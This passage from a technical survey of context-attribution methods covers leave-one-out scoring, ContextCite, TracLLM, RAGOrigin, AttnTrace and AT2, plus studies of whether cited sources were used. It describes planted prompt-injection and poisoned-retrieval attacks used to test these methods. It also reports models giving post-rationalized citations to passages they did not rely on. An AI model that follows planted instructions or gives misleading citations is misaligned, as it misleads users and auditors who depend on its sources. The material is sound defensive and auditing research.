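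A second shortcut is to remove passages in groups. The auditor could divide the 200 passages into 20 groups of ten, score the groups, keep the best two, and then score the 20 passages in those two. By the formula above, the first stage takes 400,000 tokens and the second 40,000, about a ninth of the original total. For this to work, a group's score must be close to the sum of the scores of its parts. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, the correlation between a paragraph's score and the sum of its sentences' scores was 0.97. Even so, if two groups each contained a copy of the same fact, removing either group would leave the other copy to support the answer, as happens with single passages.

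The third shortcut replaces the model with a smaller one from the same family. Scores from a Llama model with 8 billion weights had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion version, and even a 1-billion version reached 0.88. Using all the shortcuts together made attribution more than 300 times faster, so that it took less time than generating the answer. Scores from a smaller model are weaker evidence in an audit, however, because it may store fewer facts and rely on a passage that the larger model did not need.

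*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that gradually reduces each token's influence instead of deleting the token, and estimates all the leave-one-out scores together from the resulting rates of change. For a permitted error ε, it needs on the order of √log(1/ε) / ε evaluations regardless of the context's length, although each evaluation still has to process the full prompt. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no method with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor. The method's guarantee holds only if interactions among tokens weaken quickly as the groups of interacting tokens get larger. Measurements on a model with 1 billion weights were consistent with this, but frontier models are far larger. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell access to closed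 models do not normally give.

All these shortcuts aim to reproduce the leave-one-out scores, so they miss repeated facts as well.

### Random removals

ContextCite removes many passages at once. In each run it keeps or drops every passage at random, with equal chances, and measures the probability of the original answer. It then fits a simple formula that predicts this probability from the passages present:

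log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ.

Here *v*ᵢ is 1 if the run included passage *i* and 0 if it did not, and the weight *w*ᵢ becomes the passage's score. The fitting procedure, LASSO, minimizes the squared prediction errors plus a penalty, λ(|*w*₁| + … + |*w*ₙ|), which pushes the weights of most passages to zero.

This works with few runs because an answer usually depends on few passages. If *k* out of *n* passages matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly as *k* log *n*. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and a formula fitted to 32 random removals traced the answer mainly to two of them. For the small supplier file, 32 runs with half the passages in each would take about 320,000 tokens, a twelfth of the leave-one-out total. The auditor can do the runs in parallel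 and use the same runs to score every sentence in the answer.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small models, using up to 1,000 examples from each of two question-answering benchmarks and one news summarization benchmark. With 32 removals, it matched or beat leave-one-out and several methods that need less computation. When they planted a malicious instruction that changed the answer, the method ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time.

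Random removals handle two copies of a fact fairly well, because a quarter of the runs leave out both, but they do worse with more copies. If five passages state the supplier's debt, removing one of them can change the answer only when the other four are also missing, which happens in one run out of 16, or an expected two runs out of 32. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest keeping a few runs out of the fitting and checking whether the formula predicts them. An auditor should ask for this check before relying on the scores.

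*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses the results of earlier removals to choose the next one. The method uses more runs on passages that look important and on passages whose importance is still uncertain. It needed up to 30% fewer runs than existing methods for similar quality. Pan and colleagues also tested it on 200 HotpotQA questions for which people had marked the supporting sentences. With 40 runs, the top-ranked sentence was one of the marked sentences in 78% of cases, compared with 68% for an estimate based on Shapley values.

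### Repeated halving

TracLLM narrows the search in rounds. Suppose the auditor wants the five most influential of the 200 passages:

1. Split the passages into eight groups of 25.
2. Score each group, for example by its Shapley value, treating the group as a single passage.
3. Keep the five groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Split each remaining group in half and score the new groups.
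5. Continue until each of the five groups contains one passage.

This takes about six rounds of at most ten groups each, and the prompt gets shorter as the auditor discards passages. Wang and colleagues average only the largest 20% of the changes that a group causes across different orders, because a passage that completes an argument has little effect when it comes before the others. They compare this average with leave-one-out and single-passage scores, and use the highest of the three.

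With Shapley values, the method provably finds every responsible passage in two situations, provided the auditor asks for enough passages. The first is when the model gives the answer only if it reads all the responsible passages, and the second is when any one of them is enough. The proof does not cover a mixture of the two, which would occur in the supplier file if the advice needed the contract clause plus either the credit report or the letter repeating its figures.

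In the main tests, each method had to trace an attack on Llama-3.1-8B by naming the five most influential passages. In one set of tests, Wang and colleagues inserted a malicious instruction five times into documents averaging roughly 11,000 to 18,000 words and split them into 100-word passages. In the other, the model read 50 retrieved texts, up to five of which were written to produce a false answer. Precision in the table is the share of the named passages that contained planted material, and the ranges cover three datasets in each set.

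| Method | Precision, long documents | Seconds per answer | Precision, retrieved texts | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 17–21% | 182–464 | 24–34% | 19–33 |
| Each passage alone | 94–98% | 4–5 | 75–87% | 2 |
| Shapley, few orders | 68–79% | 418–1,043 | 71–82% | 108–152 |
| ContextCite, 500 removals | 72–90% | 362–648 | 74–83% | 102–180 |
| TracLLM | 94–98% | 359–645 | 78–89% | 96–144 |

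Leave-one-out did badly because the test repeated the malicious material. One planted passage was generally enough to cause the wrong answer, so removing it left others to do the same. For the same reason, trying each passage alone was nearly as accurate as TracLLM, and it took a few seconds. But when Wang and colleagues planted two texts that worked only in combination, trying passages alone found 14% of the planted passages in the long document and 36% among the retrieved texts, while TracLLM found 95% and 91%.

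The TracLLM paper also tested whether removing the five passages its method named would undo the attack. With three planted instructions in a long document, the attack succeeded in 77–96% of cases before the removal and 0–3% after it. Removing the named passages is a useful last step in any audit because it tests them together. If the answer stays the same, the auditor can set those passages aside and search again. With ten planted instructions, this process took about two searches on average.

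TracLLM's running time grew roughly in line with the length of the text. From the dataset with the shortest documents to the one with the longest, average length rose by a factor of 1.7 and running time by a factor of 1.8, from 359 to 645 seconds. Estimating Shapley values from 20 orders was about as accurate, but the time it took rose by a factor of 2.5, from 1,703 to 4,280 seconds. The difference keeps growing with length. In a single example of 40,000 words, the Shapley estimate took 18 times as long as TracLLM.

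If TracLLM's running time kept growing in proportion to the length of the text, tracing one answer through the full 600,000-word supplier file would take nearly six hours on the same hardware, assuming the model could read it all. That is acceptable for investigating a disputed decision but too slow for checking every answer. A later method, AttnTrace, saves time by using the model's attention weights instead of repeatedly removing passages.

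These accuracy figures come from tests with planted texts, which have a strong effect and are known to be the passages the method should find. An old credit report among 200 ordinary documents may have only a weak effect, just enough to change a close decision, and nobody has a list of the influential passages to check the scores against.

### Passages the retriever left out

Attribution takes much less computation with retrieval because most of the file is left out of the prompt, but the passages left out are not tested. An auditor who removes each of the five retrieved passages in turn will learn how each one affected the advice, but will learn nothing about the bank's letter, which ranked sixth and so was not in the prompt. In a long-context design, the auditor could also remove the letter and score its effect. A score near zero would suggest that the model had ignored the letter or that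 another passage contained the same information.

To test for omissions, the auditor has to add passages to the prompt. If the original advice becomes much less likely when the bank's letter is added, the omission mattered. Adding each of the other 1,795 passages in turn would take 1,795 runs of 4,800 tokens, or about 8.6 million tokens, far fewer than the 160 million needed for leave-one-out on the full file. The auditor could start with the passages that ranked just below the cutoff. However, the test requires the old version of the store, and it can miss two omitted passages that matter only together.

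Deleting a passage from the store is also a different experiment from removing it from the prompt. If someone removes one of five retrieved passages from the prompt, the model reads the other four. If someone deletes it from the store and searches again, the former sixth passage takes its place. For a passage *s*, a prompt *P*, a store *D* and a retriever that returns *K* passages, the two effects are

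in the prompt: log *p*(*R* | *Q*, *P*) − log *p*(*R* | *Q*, *P* without *s*)

in the store: log *p*(*R* | *Q*, top *K* of *D*) − log *p*(*R* | *Q*, top *K* of *D* without *s*).

Removing the report from the prompt and deleting it from the store can have quite different effects. If the sixth passage is the bank's letter, deleting the credit report from the store brings in evidence that the supplier paid, and the advice may change more than the prompt test predicts. If the sixth passage overlaps the deleted one and repeats the sentence about the debt, the advice may not change at all. The removal methods described so far keep the list of passages fixed, so they measure only the effect in the prompt. To find out what would happen without the report in the store, the auditor must delete all nine of its passages, rerun the search, and run the model on the new results.

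*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, a method that looks beyond the passages the model read for the cause of a wrong answer. When a user reports a wrong answer, the method ranks the stored texts by their similarity to the question and divides them into batches of *K*, the number the system normally retrieves. It gives the model one batch at a time and checks whether the same wrong answer comes back. Once enough batches have produced a different answer, the method stops and treats the texts examined so far as suspects.

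RAGOrigin then scores each suspect text on three measures: how close its vector is to the question's, how well its content matches the question, and how much it contributes to the wrong answer. It averages the three scores and uses a clustering method to separate the texts it identifies as responsible from the rest, so nobody has to choose a cutoff or know how many bad texts there are. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 15 attacks and seven datasets, one of them with 16.7 million texts, and report high accuracy throughout. The method needs access to the store and the reported question and answer, but not to the internals of the model or the retriever.

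Searching in batches helps with the problem of replacement. If the credit report ranks third and a letter repeating its figures ranks eighth, the second batch may also lead to advice against renewal. The company would then know that deleting the report is not enough.

But Zhang and colleagues designed RAGOrigin for deliberate attacks, in which someone writes a text to match a question closely and force a particular answer. Two of its three measures concern how closely a text matches the question. An honest document on the right subject would also score high on these, and the method has not been shown to pick out an outdated report among honest documents. It also looks for texts that produce the wrong answer, so it would not find an error that occurred because the bank's letter was missing.

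### Facts the model already knows

Removal experiments leave the model's weights unchanged. If the model learned about the supplier's debt in training, it can still use that knowledge after the auditor takes the credit report out of the prompt. Removing the report then has little effect on the answer, so the report's score is close to zero.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (July 2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this by controlling what the models had learned. They gave a copy of each of three open-weight models, LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, extra training on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They then prepared 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six passages, three from the texts used in the extra training and three from a collection left out of it. The researchers mixed the passages and had GPT-4o smooth them into a single document,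 keeping track of where each had come from.

The extra training raised accuracy when the models had no passages to read, from 42.2% to 76.6% for LLaMA3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B. The researchers then applied ContextCite, TokenShapley, AttriBoT and TracLLM to both versions of each model.

They first compared how each method ranked the same passages for the same question before and after the training. Agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical rankings and the top of the ranking counts most. The passages that appeared most important often changed once the model had learned some of the material.

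Trinh and colleagues treat this as a failure because they hold that a passage that supports the answer should keep its score even if the model already knows its content. That standard is stricter than the one behind removal experiments. If a model no longer needs a passage, its answer depends less on that passage, so a lower score is correct. The low score does not mean that the passage is irrelevant.

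In the second test, the researchers checked whether the scores could be used to tell where the knowledge came from. They added a rule to each method that labeled passages with relatively high scores as information from the context and the rest as information already in the weights. Half the passages belonged in each group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best result was 52%. The methods were not designed to make this distinction, and a different rule might have done better. However, the researchers also tried other cutoffs between high and low scores on the two smaller models, and none helped. The extra training is also only a substitute for learning from the original training data, which outsiders generally cannot inspect.

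As a simple additional check, Wang and colleagues suggest calculating the probability of the answer with no passages at all. If the assistant is likely to advise against renewal without them, its weights are enough to produce the advice. This doesn't settle whether it relied on the report when it had that as well, but it gives the auditor a reason not to read too much into a low score.

The problem is the same for long context and retrieval because it arises after the passage has reached the model. In either design, a large effect from removing the credit report is good evidence that the advice depended on it, but a small effect is hard to interpret. A small effect is easier to interpret when the documents are private. If the debt was never public and the model is unlikely to give the same advice with an empty prompt, its weights probably don't explain the small effect, and the auditor can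 focus on whether another document in the file repeats the debt.

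## Planted-text experiments on whether cited sources were used

Removal experiments take many runs of the model, and most people who read an AI system's answer never do one. Besides the answer itself, they see only its citations, which point from a sentence to a passage. If models always cited the passages they used, the auditor of the supplier advice could simply look for citations to the credit report.

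### Correct citations and faithful citations

A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on that passage when it made the statement. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites a passage that supports the answer. The citation is correct, but the model also knows the answer from training, so it may have written "Berlin" from memory and then looked for a passage that agreed. The researchers call this post-rationalization, and it would produce the same answer and citation as relying on the passage.

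The difference matters to an auditor, though not to someone who only wants to know the capital. If the assistant remembers the supplier's debt from training and cites the credit report for it, the citation will pass a check even though the assistant didn't get the figure from the report.

Some systems write the answer first and then run a separate search for passages to cite, so their citations cannot be faithful. A reader can still use these citations to check the answer, but not to learn how the model arrived at it.

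Even correctness is hard to score. The usual automatic check has a second model judge whether the cited passage implies the statement. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, object that this ignores the other passages the model could have cited. A film script that mentions inertia would pass as a source on physics, even if the retriever had also found a physics book. Xu and colleagues had people review 1,200 answers, each based on ten passages. The reviewers traced 87.0% of the statements to the passages and 9.3% to earlier statements in the same answer, as when a model draws a conclusion. They attributed only 3.1% to the model's own knowledge. However, they could judge only by comparing texts, so they would have traced a statement to a matching passage even if the model had answered from memory.

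### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues, who first posted their paper in December 2024, tested faithfulness by copying a few words from one place to another. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that the company Cohere trained to give answers with citations, and real user questions from a collection called Natural Questions. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites passages for individual phrases.
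2. The researchers choose a cited phrase, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for it.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in its prompt.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

Adding the words "Emperor penguin" to the end of an unrelated passage does not make the passage evidence about which penguin is the largest, so Wallat and colleagues took a citation to the altered passage as a sign of post-rationalization.

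The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from a random document, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 57% when the model had judged it relevant but had not cited it. The paper's main claim is that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness.

The second answer repeated the original phrase in only 63–70% of the tests, and the researchers calculated the rates from those cases. The 12%, for example, is 116 of 936 cases, out of 1,344 prepared. The 57% is likewise a share of the cases in which they altered one particular kind of passage and the phrase came back, so it does not measure the share of citations in ordinary answers that a model adds after the fact. Yet *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) presents the 57% figure as a finding about current retrieval systems in general. It also describes the answers as coming from the model's memory,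 which the test did not measure.

### A reproduction with a control

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026), using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights. Their prompt required exactly one citation at the end of every sentence. They copied the four consecutive words with the most characters from a cited sentence and added them to another passage.

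In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The summary had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

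A model might also cite the altered passage for reasons unrelated to the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore added a control, in which the model reads the same passages without the planted words, and subtracted one rate from the other:

Attr = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control).

The result is the attributable rate, the part of the effect that the planted words caused. The table gives the Qwen model's figures on four question sets, in the order Natural Questions, QAMPARI, HAGRID and RAGTruth.

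| Passage that received the words | Cited with the words | Cited without them | Attributable rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited for the claim | 14.0 / 9.1 / 14.8 / 2.9% | 0% on all four | 14.0 / 9.1 / 14.8 / 2.9 |
| Taken from a different question | 10.8 / 4.4 / 8.5 / 2.2% | 0 / 0 / 0.9 / 0.1% | 10.8 / 4.4 / 7.6 / 2.1 |
| Cited for another sentence, counting citations anywhere in the answer | 84 / 79 / 82 / 90% | 100% on all four | −15.9 / −21.1 / −18.0 / −10.4 |
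| Cited for another sentence, counting only citations for the claim | 13.0 / 13.0 / 19.7 / 10.8% | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0.2% | 13.0 / 13.0 / 19.7 / 10.6 |

For retrieved passages that the model had not cited, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, so with deterministic decoding the model repeats its original answer. The researchers picked these passages because that answer did not cite them for the claim.

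The sampling rule produced the rates of 79–90%, so they are not evidence of widespread unfaithfulness. Khan and Bhuyan chose passages that the model had already cited for another sentence, then counted a citation anywhere in the new answer. By that count, the model cited every one of those passages before Khan and Bhuyan planted anything. Counting only citations for the claim itself leaves a real effect of 11 to 20 points, though only RAGTruth had enough questions of this kind for a reliable estimate.

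The main result concerns passages that were retrieved but not cited. On the three question sets based on Wikipedia, the model cited the altered passage for 145 of 1,123 claims, or about one in eight. The rate was much lower on RAGTruth, which uses passages from the web and has longer answers. The researchers could not tell which of these differences lowered the rate. A rate from one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave on a company's contracts.

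### Training on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same Qwen model. Their developers used reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program compares the model's final answer with a reference and rewards it for a match. Since all four models started from the same weights, any difference in how they cite should come from the later training. These are their attributable rates for retrieved but uncited passages:

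| Model | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.0% | 9.1% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
| Search-R1 | 12.8% | 13.4% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| ReSearch | 14.1% | 7.5% | 13.6% | 3.6% |
| R-Search | 14.7% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents improved measurably on the original model. The only statistically significant change was R-Search's 3-point rise on RAGTruth, which is a worse result. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points, so it could have missed a small improvement.

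One simple explanation is the reward, which an agent earns for a correct answer whichever passage it cites. But the agents may also have been at a disadvantage, because they had learned to run their own searches over several turns and here had to answer from five fixed passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions.

Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the planting test to training and penalizing the model whenever a citation follows the planted words. This might work, but the model could also avoid the penalty by learning to ignore stray phrases at the end of a passage, without relying any more on the sources it cites.

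### Comparing 57% with 14%

The 57% and 14% figures both come from Natural Questions, and in both cases the researchers planted words in a passage the model had not cited. The control rate for this kind of passage is zero, so the control cannot explain the difference or show that the earlier figure was inflated.

Part of the difference between the two figures comes from what the researchers counted. Khan and Bhuyan included every claim, even if the planted words did not reappear in the new answer. If Wallat and colleagues had done the same, their 57% would be roughly 36–40%. Command R+ could also cite several passages for one phrase, so it could add the altered passage and keep the original citation, while the Qwen model had to choose one. Wallat and colleagues also used passages that the model had classified as relevant, which probably made the model more likely to cite them. The models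 also differ greatly in size and training. Because of all these differences, the two figures do not show whether newer models cite more faithfully, or which of the two models is worse.

### What a moved citation shows

A change of citation after words are planted does not prove that the model ignored the source it cited first. In the Joker example, the model may have known the answer from training and chosen a citation by matching words. Or it may have taken the answer from the article about Ledger both times and matched words only when choosing what to cite, in which case the original citation was faithful. The planted words could also have changed which passage the model used the second time.

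Both teams acknowledge this problem in part. Wallat and colleagues note that they assume the added text does not change where the model looks for its answer, and that checking this would require studying the model's internal states. Khan and Bhuyan note that their prompt told the model to use only the passages, and that the altered passage did contain the words of the claim. Citing it could therefore count as following instructions. They did not examine a sample of cases by hand to see how often this explanation applies.

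A model that answers from memory may keep citing the same passage because it is still the best match, so an unchanged citation does not prove that the model used the passage either. The 14% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of unfaithful citations.

The test does show that citations are fragile, because four words containing no evidence can redirect one. This fits with *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a study of one model's internals, which found that the model chose citations by shallow cues and produced the answer separately. Whatever the cause, this fragility is a problem for an auditor, because anyone who can edit a document in the supplier file might be able to draw citations toward it and away from the credit report without changing the advice.

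### Changing the fact in the passages

*Cited but Unused* tests reliance more directly. The researchers chose a value, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. A model that gives the false value must have taken it from the passages, while one that repeats the original value must have got it elsewhere, presumably from memory.

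The six tested models repeated the original value for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, which has about 14 billion weights. The four models with more than 1.5 billion weights attached a citation to 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for claims from the passages.

The test also shows that a model can recall a fact and still not use it in its answer. Qwen2.5-7B could state 220 of the values without being given any text, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of them.

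These rates depend on how the researchers changed the value. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when they moved a year by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200. A model that does not repeat an absurd date may have read the passage and rejected it, rather than not used it. The 14-billion-parameter model often gave the false value but added the true one and a note that the source looked wrong. The researchers also at first left the passage titles unchanged, so a model could still read the original year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

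The test uses a passage that contradicts the model's memory, but in ordinary use the two usually agree, and either one is then enough to produce the answer.

The researchers also ran four automatic support checkers on the claims. None was reliably better than chance at telling whether a claim came from memory or from the passages. The researchers explain this by saying that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This explains ordinary use well, because even a perfect checker would approve such a citation. It does not fully explain this experiment, because none of the 35 passages or sets of passages that Qwen2.5-7B cited for claims from memory contained the value it gave. A careful reader could have noticed the mismatch, so the checkers also failed at judging support.

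### Citations in long documents

Both planting experiments used a few short passages, far less text than the 200 documents in the supplier file. *Cited but Unused* varied the number of passages and found no significant effect, with rates of 9.1% for one passage and 7.7% for ten, but even ten passages make a short prompt.

Benchmarks with longer texts mostly measure correctness. *MMLongCite* (2025), which tests models on long collections of text and images, uses two common measures. Citation recall is whether the cited sources together support the statement. Citation precision is whether each source is necessary, meaning the statement would lose its support without it. Like leave-one-out scoring, citation precision has trouble with repeated facts. If the assistant cited both the credit report and the letter that repeats its figures, neither citation would count as necessary. *One Fact, Many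 Places* (2026) describes a related problem in which a long document may contain the same fact in several places, but the benchmark accepts only one as the correct citation.

In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about PDF documents averaging 40.6 pages. Each model had to answer and mark the exact area of the page that contained the evidence. The table shows five models. The answer score is out of 100, and the other columns give the score when both the answer and the marked area had to be right.

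| Model | Answer alone | Answer and area, all questions | One document | Several documents, evidence in one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 | 61.7 | 56.9 |
| Seed2.0-Pro | 81.3 | 44.1 | 51.9 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 | 25.0 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 | 20.2 | 18.5 |

Seed2.0-Pro scored much lower with extra documents, but the best model did not. The questions also differed between the two columns, so this is weak evidence about the effect of length. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in this test.

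The gap between the first two scores does not show that the models answered from memory, because Ma and colleagues had removed the questions that a large model could answer without any document. When Qwen3.6-Plus answered correctly, it had probably found the evidence, even though it marked the wrong place. This is the reverse of post-rationalization, in that the model used a source and failed to cite it. So if the supplier advice does not cite the credit report, the auditor still cannot rule out that the model used it.

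The benchmark probably contains few repeated facts. To find the crucial evidence, Ma and colleagues hid one piece at a time and checked whether a strong model could still answer the question. They discarded questions for which no single piece was crucial, which would tend to remove questions whose answer appears twice.

Even when the prompt was short, longer answers in the tests by Xu and colleagues had a larger share of uncited statements, with a correlation of 0.68. Two models that other researchers had trained specifically to cite long texts left 44% and 45% of their statements uncited, compared with 20% for GPT-4o, which gave much shorter answers.

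*L-CiteEval* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares the two designs directly. It tested 11 models on contexts of up to 48,000 tokens and also tried retrieval on the same tasks. Retrieval clearly improved the citations of open-weight models, while the answers got slightly worse. This favors retrieval on citation correctness, but the models are from 2024 and the longest context was about a seventeenth of the supplier file. Tang and colleagues call this an improvement in faithfulness, but they measured whether the cited text supported the answer. It is still unknown whether models rely less on the sources they cite as the context grows.

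### Real evidence about the wrong drug

A model can also rely on a real source but misstate what the source is about. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, preprint, July 2026) studied medical retrieval systems that answer a question about one drug with clinical evidence about another. The evidence and the citation are real, and the usual automatic checks for invented claims and unsupported statements do not detect the error.

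In a benchmark designed to make models attribute clinical evidence to the wrong drug, 13 models made this error at rates between 8% and 87% under the hardest conditions. Extra training on medical text did not prevent it, and some of the medical models reached 86.7%. When Caruzzo and colleagues removed the evidence that models could misattribute, this error disappeared, but the models that still failed made up evidence instead. In a retrieval system already in use, they found the error in 7.8% of 740 drug-disease pairs, and in 13.6% for recently approved drugs. These rates are a better guide to everyday risk than the benchmark rates, though they come from a single system.

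A removal experiment would show that such a passage influenced the answer, but not that it was about the wrong drug. In the supplier case, the credit report might describe another company with a similar name. Caruzzo and colleagues tested a check for whether the cited evidence is about the drug in the question. According to human judgments, 97.0% of the answers it flagged cited evidence about the wrong drug, and it caught 98.7% of all such answers. An auditor could make the same check by hand on five retrieved passages if each passage still includes the company's name after the system splits up the documents.

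## Studies of model internals that trace sources

The planting test could not show where a model's answer came from. Several research groups have tried to find this out by studying models' internal states. Many of their methods use numbers that the model computes anyway while it writes, so they can take much less time than removal experiments, but they require access to those numbers.

### Attention as a guide to influence

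Attention heads are the parallel units that compute a model's attention weights. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them across its layers, and within each head the weights for each new token add up to 1. The obvious way to trace an answer is to average the weight each passage received over all heads and all tokens of the answer. If the credit report got far more weight than the other 199 documents, it would look like the source of the advice.

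*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reports that averaging attention weights over all heads works for some models and fails badly for others. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini read an account of a football game and wrote that a kicker had scored from 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head gave high weights to exactly those three numbers in the account, but the average was highest for a token that seemed unrelated to them.

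Part of the trouble is noise, because averaging over a whole passage dilutes the few informative attention weights with many that carry little information. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) found in *AttnTrace* that the weight within a passage tends to collect on a few tokens, often periods. They suspect that the model uses these tokens to gather the sentence's content, which would fit Li's finding that models store conclusions on punctuation and line breaks.

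Competition between passages causes a different error. Because the weights in a head add up to 1, two passages that would lead to the same answer have to share them. Wang and colleagues derived a limit on the largest weight that any one of *m* such tokens can receive:

largest weight ≤ 1 / [1 + (*m* − 1) exp(−‖*q*‖ √(2*m*λ/*D*))].

Here *q* is the query, *D* is its length, and λ measures how much the keys of the *m* tokens differ. If the keys are identical, λ is zero and the limit is 1/*m*. The limit is not very informative when the keys differ a lot. But in an experiment that kept the total length fixed, the largest weight fell as the researchers planted more texts with the same message. In the supplier file, the credit report and the letter that repeats its figures could each look about half as important as either would alone.

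### AttnTrace

AttnTrace, the method Wang and colleagues built, deals with both problems. With their default settings and the 200 supplier documents, it would work as follows:

1. Pick 80 of the 200 documents at random.
2. Give the model these documents, the question and the original answer, and record the attention from the answer to every token of the documents.
3. Score each document by the average weight of its five highest tokens, ignoring the rest.
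4. Repeat this with 30 random selections in all.
5. Average the scores of each document and list the highest.

A selection that includes the credit report has about a 60% chance of leaving out the letter that repeats the report's figures. In those runs, the report does not share its weight with the letter.

Together, the 30 runs process 12 times the file's length. For the small version of the supplier file, with 200 passages of 100 tokens, that is 240,000 tokens, compared with 4 million for leave-one-out. With AttnTrace, the total grows in proportion to the text, so 200 passages take 40 times as many tokens as five, compared with 1,600 times as many for leave-one-out. Retrieval still makes attribution easier than a long context does, but by much less than removal experiments suggest.

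Wang and colleagues tested AttnTrace on the same planted attacks and datasets as TracLLM, the method that narrows its search in rounds, and measured precision in the same way.

| Method | Precision, long documents | Seconds per answer | Precision, retrieved texts | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to cite | 21–25% | 2–3 | 61–74% | 1 |
| Average attention | 72–81% | 2–3 | 75–87% | 1 |
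| AT2 (described below) | 86–95% | 3–4 | 60–66% | 1–2 |
| TracLLM | 94–98% | 359–645 | 78–89% | 96–144 |
| AttnTrace | 96–99% | 19–44 | 89–96% | 6–9 |

AttnTrace's largest gain in accuracy over TracLLM came on HotpotQA, where the model read 50 retrieved texts. Its precision and recall (the share of planted texts that it found) were both 0.95, against 0.80 for TracLLM, and it took about 8 seconds per answer instead of 135. On long documents the two methods were nearly equal in accuracy, so the gain there was mostly speed. AttnTrace also found 98–99% of the planted passages when two of them worked only in combination. Testing each passage alone is even faster but fails in this case.

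These are attacks, though, and an instruction to give a particular answer probably draws more attention than an outdated credit report does. Nobody has shown that the method would identify the report.

### Learning which heads to trust

AT2, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, keeps the heads separate instead of averaging them. It gives each head *h* a coefficient θₕ and scores a passage *s* as

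score(*s*) = Σ θₕ × (attention from the answer to *s* in head *h*).

To set the coefficients, the researchers removed random parts of the text 32 times for each of 2,000 training examples, measured how the probability of the original answer changed, and adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted those changes. This training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, and a developer has to repeat it for every new model. Afterwards, tracing an answer takes less than half the time of a single run. ContextCite needs at least 32 runs per answer, so this method needs fewer runs in total after about 2,000 answers.

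In the researchers' own tests, AT2 did about as well as ContextCite with many removals, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from general examples worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. But on the retrieved texts in the table above, AT2 did worse than average attention, which it was supposed to improve on. Wang and colleagues suggest that the important heads differ between tasks, and that AT2 does nothing about passages competing for attention. Before relying on AT2, an auditor should compare its scores with the effects of a few real removals on the company's own documents.

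AT2 learns to predict the effects of removal, so it probably shares the weaknesses of removal. Trinh and colleagues found that passages can lose their scores once the model knows their content. They did not test AT2, but nothing in its training should make it behave differently.

### Retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), Wu, Wang and colleagues introduced the idea that a few attention heads do most of the retrieval from a model's context. They hid a sentence at random places in unrelated texts of up to 50,000 tokens and asked the model about it. Each time the model copied a token from the hidden sentence, they recorded which heads had given that token their highest attention weight. A head counted as a retrieval head if it did this for at least a tenth of the sentence's tokens on average. About 3–6% of the heads in every model studied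 met this threshold.

Switching off the top 50 heads made every model fail the test more than half the time, while switching off 50 random heads did much less damage. In one case the hidden sentence was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, but the altered model produced a fluent recommendation to go to the beach. Performance hardly fell on questions that the model could answer directly from memory. An auditor might therefore be able to watch these heads to tell whether an answer came from the documents or from the weights.

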